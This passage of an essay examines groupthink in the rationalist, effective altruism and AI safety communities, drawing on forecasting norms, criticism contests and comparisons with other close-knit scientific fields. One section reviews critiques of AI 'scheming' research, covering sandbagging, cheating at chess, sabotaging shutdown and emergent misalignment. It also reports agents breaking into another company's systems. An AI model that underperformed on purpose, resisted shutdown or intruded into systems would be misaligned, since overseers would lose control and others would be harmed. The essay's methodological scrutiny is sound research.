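Rose lists Janis's nine remedies for groupthink. The leader should encourage criticism and at first keep quiet about his own preference. To counter insulation, Janis recommended parallel groups, advice from trusted colleagues elsewhere, and outside experts. The group should also split into smaller groups at times to assess proposals. Every meeting should have at least one devil's advocate, who argues against the plan regardless of their own view. A group in a conflict should take extra time to interpret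 its rivals' warning signals. Before announcing a decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider it. Rose calls for more research on whether these remedies work.

The rationalist community developed its own norms for catching mistakes, and many people in effective altruism and AI safety adopted them. Most were designed for individuals and online discussions rather than committees.

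### How the norms should work

Members of the community often give forecasts as numbers, such as "a 20% chance" instead of "unlikely". Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a researcher privately thinks an event has a 20% chance, while her colleagues say 60%. If she says 20%, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²). If she repeats her colleagues' 60%, it doubles to 0.32 (0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6²). Bets discourage conformity in the same way, with money instead of points.

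Neither works well for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the result. Two people can still bet on it if the sceptic pays the worried person up front and gets back a larger sum if humanity survives. But if the bet ran until 2100, most of the people who made it would die before it was settled.

Writers also state how confident they are in each claim, so critics can see which claims to challenge. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, so they can reward a strong argument for a conclusion they reject. However, both sites give more weight to established users' votes.

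In a technique called "double crux", two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it were wrong. They try to find an issue on which both their positions depend. For example, two researchers may disagree about whether to publish a way to attack AI models. If both positions depend on whether criminals already know the method, they can investigate that instead of arguing about openness in general.

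An adversarial collaboration is a larger project of the same kind, in which people with opposing views design tests together and try to reach a joint conclusion. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The community also offers prizes for criticism, and LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess posts at least a year old.

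| Janis's remedy | Nearest practice in the community | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leader encourages criticism | Separate votes, stated confidence, prizes | Critics choose their own targets |
| Leader withholds a preference | None | Prominent people often publish their estimates |
| Parallel groups under different leaders | None by design | Organisations share funders and advisers |
| Advice from trusted colleagues elsewhere | Sharing drafts | Many readers belong to the community |
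| Outside experts | Commissioned reviews, adversarial collaborations | Occasional rather than routine |
| Devil's advocate | Red-teaming (deliberately looking for flaws) | Often left to volunteers |
| Second-chance meeting | LessWrong's annual review | Covers posts, not decisions |

The norm of stating one's confidence can work against Janis's advice to leaders. A newcomer who sees that several respected researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 25% may settle on a similar number before thinking the question through. Collecting everyone's estimates before sharing any would keep the benefit of the numbers and avoid most of this problem.

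More fundamentally, Janis's remedies apply to a group making a decision, whereas most of the community's norms apply to discussion. A critic on a forum can't make a grant panel reconsider a grant. Some organisations have procedures for this, such as the outside panel that SFF consulted about disputed proposals in 2026, but forum norms don't require them.

### Do assigned critics and critical norms work?

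Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested devil's advocacy. In the first, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the rest of their group were scripted, and for some participants, one message argued for a much higher sum. Some of these participants believed this was the sender's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the sender to play devil's advocate.

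Although the arguments were identical, participants who faced a sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

The second experiment, published in 2001, used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of what the advocate was arguing, or knew it was the same. None of these advocates led participants to produce more or better solutions, but a sincere dissenter did. The benefit disappeared even when the advocate believed the position they had been asked to argue. Nemeth's team suggested that people engage less with someone who is playing a part, partly because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

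These experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right decision. Devil's advocates may also do more good in groups that already disagree. When groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options, a devil's advocate made them less likely to escalate their commitment to a choice, but only if the members had started with different preferences.

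A safety researcher who argues as an exercise that AI poses little danger is therefore probably a poor substitute for someone who believes it. The Catholic Church offers a precedent for consulting sincere critics. It abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983, but later asked Christopher Hitchens, one of Mother Teresa's fiercest critics, to argue against making her a saint. The Church heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

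Sincerity matters less when other people can check the critic's work. If someone is paid to break a safeguard and succeeds, it makes no difference whether they expected to. So red-teaming should work better for AI models than for the community's assumptions about the future.

There is better evidence for a general norm of criticism than for assigned critics. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) reports two studies of groups in which some facts were known to every member and others to only one. A norm of critical thought improved the groups' decisions, but a norm of consensus did not. Consensus groups placed more value on the facts everyone already knew. In the second study, the norms had no effect on people who decided alone, which suggests that they work by changing how members treat one another's information.

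This supports the rationalists' belief that a culture of criticism can help. But Postmes and colleagues did not study groups that welcome criticism of some beliefs and discourage criticism of others, as critics say the effective altruism and AI safety communities do.

### What did the 2022 criticism contest reward?

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) helped run a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. According to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*, the money came through the FTX Future Fund.

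Several winners criticised powerful organisations. The largest prize, $25,000, went jointly to two posts that rebuilt and criticised the cost-effectiveness model of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Critical reviews of CEA's own movement-building work and of Open Philanthropy's $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform won prizes of $5,000.

The winner most relevant to AI safety was Jennifer Lin, who received $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines. The judges called Cotra's report a standard reference. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could be scaled up to AGI, and whether anyone could describe a range of alternative designs small enough to search but sure to contain one that would work. The judges thought these doubts concerned the core of the report.

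At least one entry affected an organisation's plans. The entry, which won $1,000, argued that GiveWell had paid too little attention to how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell agreed that accounting more fully for this would lower its estimate of deworming's value, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which attacked the contest itself. He argued that effective altruists welcomed criticism of their tactics, and mostly of their strategy, but only within a framework they took for granted. He listed 21 of its assumptions, including utilitarian ethics, an emphasis on what can be measured, and giving out money through grant applications. The judging criteria favoured criticism that was "constructive and action-relevant" and that mattered to "our ability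 to do the most good as a movement". Someone who thinks the movement should not exist would struggle to meet the second criterion.

The judges gave Mowshowitz $1,000, although many of them disagreed with him. This shows that they could reward an unwelcome argument, but not that the argument would have changed how they judged the other entries.

By one later count, which left out Mowshowitz's essay, only four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism as a whole. That count means little without knowing how many such entries there were and how good they were. One judge noted that the movement's loudest online opponents had not taken part. Another suspected that entries questioning the movement's foundations tended to make fewer practical recommendations, because it takes a lot of work to develop new foundations and also decide what to do about them. If so, a preference for practical advice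 would put the deepest criticism at a disadvantage even if no judge objected to such criticism.

The essay that warned about taking Bankman-Fried's money won nothing, but one of the judges publicly recommended it when the results came out.

Contests can also spread the organisers' assumptions, since entrants have to learn their framework to criticise it well. Ahmed and colleagues count prizes and forecasting among the ways the AI safety community passes on its ideas.

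### An adversarial collaboration that changed few minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the questions on which their disagreement depended. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the median estimates.

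| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |

Each group's median moved by a fifth of its starting value, which left a very large gap, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had moved them. The groups generally summarised each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own account, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

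The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even that question was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

The exercise still showed where the two groups disagreed. Their estimates for the next thousand years, which covered extinction and large falls in population or well-being, were fairly close. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the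 danger.

Failing to agree is also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their collaboration had shifted someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The institute asked a different question, but these results suggest that people in the AI risk debate are not unusually stubborn.

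For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to this can be reasonable, since ten well-informed colleagues changing their minds is evidence. But the evidence is much weaker if nine of them are following the tenth. Asking people to record why they changed their estimates before they hear others' reasons would help to distinguish independent judgment from conformity.

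Numerical forecasts have been more useful on questions that were settled quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while AI experts gave 24.6%. AI experts therefore have a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about the speed of progress, though the result does not test either group's estimate of extinction risk.

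### Do published papers follow similar norms?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) reports a pilot study of only ten alignment papers, all coded by one person. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met the standard for transparency, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

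Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common in the field, because the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 27.8%. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of ten papers, since the interval includes rates above one in four. The method would also miss any replication published after the paper itself. And the pilot had no comparison group from mainstream machine learning, where, as Navaie acknowledges, independent replication is uncommon too. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

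A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 on a scale from 0 to 2. All eight scored 0 for structured accounts of uncertainty, which would list assumptions and unknowns and state the remaining risk. For independent verification, the four papers on training models with human preferences averaged 0.75, the papers on interpretability and robustness scored 1 each, and the two on red-teaming and safety evaluation scored 0. Navaie writes that verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but this is true only of the red-teaming and safety evaluation group.

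If these few papers are typical, alignment researchers readily admit limitations in print but seldom state their uncertainty as systematically as forum norms encourage. This doesn't show that rationalists abandon their norms when they publish, because many of the people who wrote the papers have no connection to the rationalist community.

Navaie proposes publishing red-team reports alongside major safety claims and using a lottery to choose some claims for independent checks. Funders would spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent results. A lottery has an advantage over a prize because neither the researchers nor their critics can steer it towards an easy target. Navaie also recommends devil's advocates, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that recruiting people who really disagree would work better.

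### Dissent in general, or dissent in an approved style?

On a favourable reading, these norms reward dissent more than those of most fields. Few academic disciplines would pay $20,000 for a review that undermined one of their standard references, or give a prize to someone who attacked the prize itself. On a less favourable reading, the community rewards dissent only when critics write in its style and share its premises. Navaie cites a critic, Williams, who warns that conformity of style and deference to status could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas".

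Both readings could be partly right, but the evidence that shared premises matter is better than the evidence about style. The contest's organizers asked in their published criteria for criticism that would help the movement, whereas complaints about style rest mostly on impressions.

An experiment could separate the effects of an objection's style and its premises on how readers judge it. Researchers would collect some objections that accept the community's premises, such as that a safety technique will fail on larger models, and others that reject them, such as that advanced AI is unlikely to seek power. They would write two versions of each objection with the same evidence, one using probabilities, cruxes and statements of confidence, and the other in the style of a historian's essay. Each reader would see one randomly chosen version, rate its quality and, separately, say whether they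 agreed with it.

If readers rated the historian's version lower for quality, they would be filtering arguments by style. Testing for a bias towards shared premises would also require ratings from outside specialists, because objections to those premises might get low marks simply for being worse arguments. The specialists may be biased too, so they should also rate objections to their own field's premises. Those ratings would help show whether the AI safety community is more or less open to dissent than other fields.

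An easier test would be to judge the 2022 contest again. About 236 of the entries did not come in through the private form, and most of those should still be on the forum. Michael Nielsen, a prizewinner, suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. If this panel chose many of the same winners, the original judges' premises probably mattered little. If it chose very different ones, a neutral panel would have to read the entries the two panels disagreed on.

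Researchers could also ask the organisations criticised by the winners what they changed in response. If the organisations tended to fix faulty estimates but leave basic assumptions alone, that would fit the less favourable reading, unless they could explain why the deeper objections were wrong.

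## How does AI safety compare with string theory and other tight-knit fields?

Critics have accused several other research communities of groupthink. Most of these cases are famous because something seemed to go wrong, so they share the selection bias in Janis's choice of fiascos. A close-knit group that did well is therefore a useful comparison.

### String theory

In string theory, elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Its supporters hope it will unite gravity with quantum theory. Many theorists switched to it in 1984, when it turned out to solve problems that had looked insurmountable. But the strings would be so small that no existing experiment could detect them.

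Two books criticizing string theory appeared in 2006. In one, *Not Even Wrong*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained that the theory made no predictions and that nobody knew exactly what it was. Physics Today's reviewer thought Woit was also trying to show widespread irrationality and dishonesty among string theorists, and found too many straw men and digressions in his argument.

The other book, Lee Smolin's *The Trouble With Physics*, cites Janis directly. Smolin had worked on both string theory and a rival, loop quantum gravity. He thought string theorists were unusually confident and uniform in their opinions, identified strongly with their group, took little interest in outsiders' ideas, read the evidence optimistically and underestimated the risk of being wrong. He noted that this closely resembled Janis's description of groupthink, though he found string theorists "more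 open-minded and self-critical" individually than as a group.

In Smolin's best example, many string theorists believed Stanley Mandelstam had proved that the theory's calculations never produce infinite answers, but few had read the proof. When Smolin checked it, he found that Mandelstam had ruled out only one of the ways infinities could arise.

Smolin also reported that at six leading American physics departments, 20 of the 22 tenured particle physicists who had earned their doctorates after 1981 had made their names in string theory or related work. First Things' *String orthodoxy* quotes him as saying that some young string theorists felt constrained to work on the subject. The hiring figures show how dominant string theory was, but departments might have hired the same people if the field had simply attracted the best candidates. Similarly, Juan Maldacena's 1997 paper linking string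 theory to ordinary quantum theories is among the most cited in theoretical physics, which could reflect its usefulness, the number of string theorists, or both.

Joseph Polchinski, who wrote a standard textbook on string theory, reviewed both books in *Guest Blogger*. He accepted that social pressures exist but thought Smolin and Woit had exaggerated them. He argued that string theorists included mavericks who had done important work in other areas of physics and would leave if they saw a more promising direction. He added that people from neighbouring fields were moving into string theory.

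This answers the charge of insulation well, but the charge of conformity less well. People trained in one approach may not recognise a better one, and changing fields can harm the career of someone without a permanent job. In a second exchange, Polchinski acknowledged a reasonable concern that younger theorists trained mainly in string theory might find it harder to move into other fields (*Guest Post*, 2007).

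Polchinski also disputed one of Smolin's examples of groupthink. Smolin had written that Polchinski and a colleague ignored the question of whether a quantum theory they relied on was mathematically well defined. Polchinski replied that he and Smolin had discussed the question in detail while Smolin was writing the book, so even if Smolin was right about the physics, it had not been ignored.

Smolin (2007) wrote in *Lee Smolin's response* that he had originally thought the concept of groupthink did not fully apply to string theorists, but the reaction to the book changed his mind. He now thought a few of them had given textbook examples of it by calling their critics cranks and proudly refusing to read the books, though the vast majority of those he had met were friendly. Polchinski thought much of the hostility was a natural response to a distorted account of the facts.

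The two men couldn't settle whether string theorists were conforming because they disagreed about whether string theory was a good bet. Polchinski accepted that a conclusive test might be far off. Without one, insiders can see the field's agreement as good judgement while outsiders see it as groupthink.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's researchers could test their favourite idea, but only slowly. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the disease begins when amyloid-beta, a fragment of a larger protein, builds up in the brain. They had good reason to think so, because rare mutations in the gene for the larger protein cause the disease in middle age, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of that gene, usually develop amyloid deposits.

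In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the health news site STAT whose ideas about Alzheimer's disease differed from the amyloid hypothesis. They told her that the hypothesis's supporters had for decades influenced which papers leading journals published, who received grants and who was invited to speak at conferences. Rejected applicants often blame the reviewers, so comparing how reviewers scored equally good proposals for and against the hypothesis would give stronger evidence than these accounts.

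Meanwhile, one drug after another removed amyloid or blocked its production without helping patients. Defenders of the hypothesis said the trials had treated people too late, and they may have been partly right. In a trial of lecanemab published in 2023, people with early Alzheimer's who took the drug declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which some doctors consider too small for patients to notice.

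So amyloid probably does contribute to Alzheimer's, but reviewers may still have given too little money to other promising ideas. The AI safety community could likewise be right about its main claim and pay too little attention to the alternatives. If advanced AI proves dangerous, that won't show that funders chose the best ways to make it safe.

### Ape language and AI "scheming"

The most discussed comparison within AI safety is with attempts to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argued that research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, was repeating that earlier field's mistakes.

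In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a human child and taught her 132 signs. She signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Other apes seemed to do even better, and by 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. But they relied on striking anecdotes and rarely asked how often combinations like "water bird" would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, videotaped his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted Nim's signs. The videos showed that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

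Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, found similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, so the models may simply have been following instructions. In a study of models cheating at chess, the definition of cheating included some unexpected moves that might just have been bad.

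They also proposed a useful way to check whether a result seems alarming mainly because of the story around it, which is to swap in a harmless story. If a model is told to finish its maths problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, that sounds like resistance to human control. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might be inconsistent in much the same way, and nobody would call that dangerous.

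Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers, but they gave no count. They called groupthink a risk and did not claim to have shown it. Someone could check the claim by mapping who wrote the papers and seeing whether researchers outside that circle got weaker results from the same tests.

One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, including the need for better controls when estimating how often models misbehave. But the researcher defended using single examples in red-teaming, since one failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model always behaves well. The researcher also thought it was right to describe models as having beliefs and goals, because if a model plays a character, users still have to deal with that character's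 goals.

This response was much better than the one Smolin described. But Summerfield and colleagues had made a good response easier by criticising only the field's methods and saying the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

### Did scheming research improve?

The criticism continued in mainstream machine learning. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the ICML conference, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues examined studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception. They looked closely at "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. When they scored the same model answers in slightly different ways, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate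 of about 6% may therefore have found little more than the effect of unusual training data.

Some corrections came from inside the community. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that reported models sabotaging attempts to shut them down, and a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, which found a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour in ambiguous instructions. Researchers also report less alarming results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

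*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming outside the laboratory by searching more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, compared with a 1.7-fold rise in posts discussing scheming. These incidents answer the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived experiments, but they include cases in which a model disobeyed without hiding anything. The rise could also reflect growing use of AI agents, since the study didn't measure incidents per user.

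The analogy with apes works best for claims about what a system intends. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport questioned whether the reasoning OpenAI published after its agents' July 2026 attack revealed any plotting, since a model had produced the text in response to prompts. But the agents did break into another company's systems, whatever they "meant". Nim hadn't learned language if he didn't mean anything by his signs, but an AI agent can do serious damage without intending to.

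### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in biomedical research. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, typically at about 61, with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

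After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the additional papers came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield, and they drew on different and more recent research. The increase was largest for the most influential work, with the number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up among the most cited 1% rising by about 38%.

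Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block newcomers' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judged federal grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous expert. Subfields that had lost especially accomplished stars saw the most new work, which fits this explanation. Newcomers also seemed slower to enter subfields where the remaining researchers often wrote papers together, but that difference could have been due to chance.

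The newcomers mostly added to existing ideas rather than overturning them, so these results don't show that the stars had been wrong. The newcomers also published less in their previous subfields, so science as a whole did not produce more papers. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

Still, they suggest that prominent people in AI safety could discourage newcomers without trying to. A young researcher may avoid a question because a famous researcher seems to have settled it. Leaders could reduce this effect by saying publicly which of their conclusions they most want challenged. In AI safety, however, some well-known figures also advise funders or evaluate grants, so they may have more direct control than most of the stars did.

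### Can researchers share too much?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study a related problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his models, researchers choose between an established theory with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. They test the new theory only while they think it is probably better. They share their results with their contacts, and everyone updates their beliefs accordingly.

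Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Ten researchers with no initial preference each test the new method ten times, and give it up if it works less than half the time. Each has about a 26% chance of being misled. If they pool all 100 results, the chance of being misled falls to about 13%, but if they are misled, all ten give up at once and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each judges only their own results, the chance that all ten give up is less than one in 500,000.

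In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections between researchers were more likely to settle on the better theory, though they took longer. He later found that stubbornness could have a similar effect, because researchers with strong initial opinions keep testing an unpopular theory. Too much stubbornness combined with too little contact was harmful, because the community might never agree. His real-world example was research on the cause of stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria were responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

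But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that less communication helps only when the community is small, there is little data and the two theories are hard to tell apart. If the new method in the example worked 70% of the time, 100 pooled results would almost never be misleading, so the researchers would have no reason to withhold them from one another.

Some questions in AI safety fit that narrow range, such as which of two similar training methods makes models slightly more honest. A few teams could usefully work on these separately for several months before comparing results. Zollman's model is less useful for the question of whether future AI will seek power, because researchers can't yet test this. Working more separately could stop them from copying one another's opinions, but it wouldn't give them better evidence.

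### A close-knit group that succeeded

The phage group, which helped found molecular biology, had several of the features that worry critics of AI safety. It formed in the early 1940s around Max Delbrück, who worked with Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück had strong opinions, and from 1945 newcomers learned the group's methods at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor.

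The group did extremely well. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase provided some of the best early evidence that genes are made of DNA. A year later James Watson, who had been Luria's student, worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

Phages multiply in under an hour, so a researcher with a new idea could often test it by the next day. In 1944 Delbrück also persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages, so laboratories could easily check each other's results. Researchers who study scheming, by contrast, define deception in different ways and use different tests, as Gupta and colleagues complain, so two studies that seem to disagree may not have measured the same thing.

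But this agreement also made it harder to correct a mistake. Delbrück long doubted that some phages can lie dormant inside bacteria for many generations. None of his seven phages did, so the group's own experiments were unlikely to correct him. André Lwoff, who worked in Paris with different bacteria, demonstrated it around 1950. If AI safety researchers agreed on standard tests, they would likewise need some colleagues to keep using others.

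### Where AI safety differs

The entries for funders and size in this table are rough, since none of these communities has clear boundaries.

| Community | Funders | Decisive experiments | Outside critics | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory in 2006 | A few government agencies and many universities | None within reach | Other physicists, some of them former string theorists | Probably over a thousand |
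| Amyloid research | One dominant public funder in the US, plus drug companies | Clinical trials that take years | Many, but they complained of lacking money | Thousands |
| Ape language in the 1970s | A few grant-makers | Possible once someone recorded and counted the signs | Linguists and psychologists | A few small teams |
| Phage group | Several foundations and universities | Often overnight | Geneticists, biochemists and other phage researchers | Three at first, dozens later |
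| AI safety in 2026 | One funder gives about half the philanthropic money, and AI companies pay their own staff | Quick for existing models, unavailable for future ones | Many in mainstream machine learning | More than 1,100 |

AI safety shares features with both the best and the worst fields at correcting mistakes. Research on existing models can move almost as fast as the phage group's did, while research on future systems is closer to string theory. Researchers' success with existing models can lead people to trust their judgment about future ones more than their record justifies.

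The field can change direction quickly after disappointing experimental results. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers for it. Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind moved away from some of its own work in the area. This supports Polchinski's view that researchers leave an approach when they see a better one, at least when choosing between safety methods.

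AI systems also keep changing, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. Terrace could show that the chimpanzee Nim had not learned language, and later chimpanzees would not be much cleverer. But a careful study showing that a 2025 model didn't scheme is weaker evidence about a model released in 2026. This is a good reason to keep testing new models, but it also lets researchers dismiss any reassuring result by pointing to the next model. They could guard against this by stating before each release what they expect the model to do and how much they would lower their risk estimate if it didn't.

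Finally, AI safety researchers think that overlooking a real danger could be catastrophic, while ending ape language research too soon would not have killed anyone. Some might therefore accept weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes affect how researchers read the evidence invites groupthink. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will probably burn down. Similarly, a company could take precautions against an AI system that has a 5% chance of scheming while its researchers keep reporting the chance as 5%.
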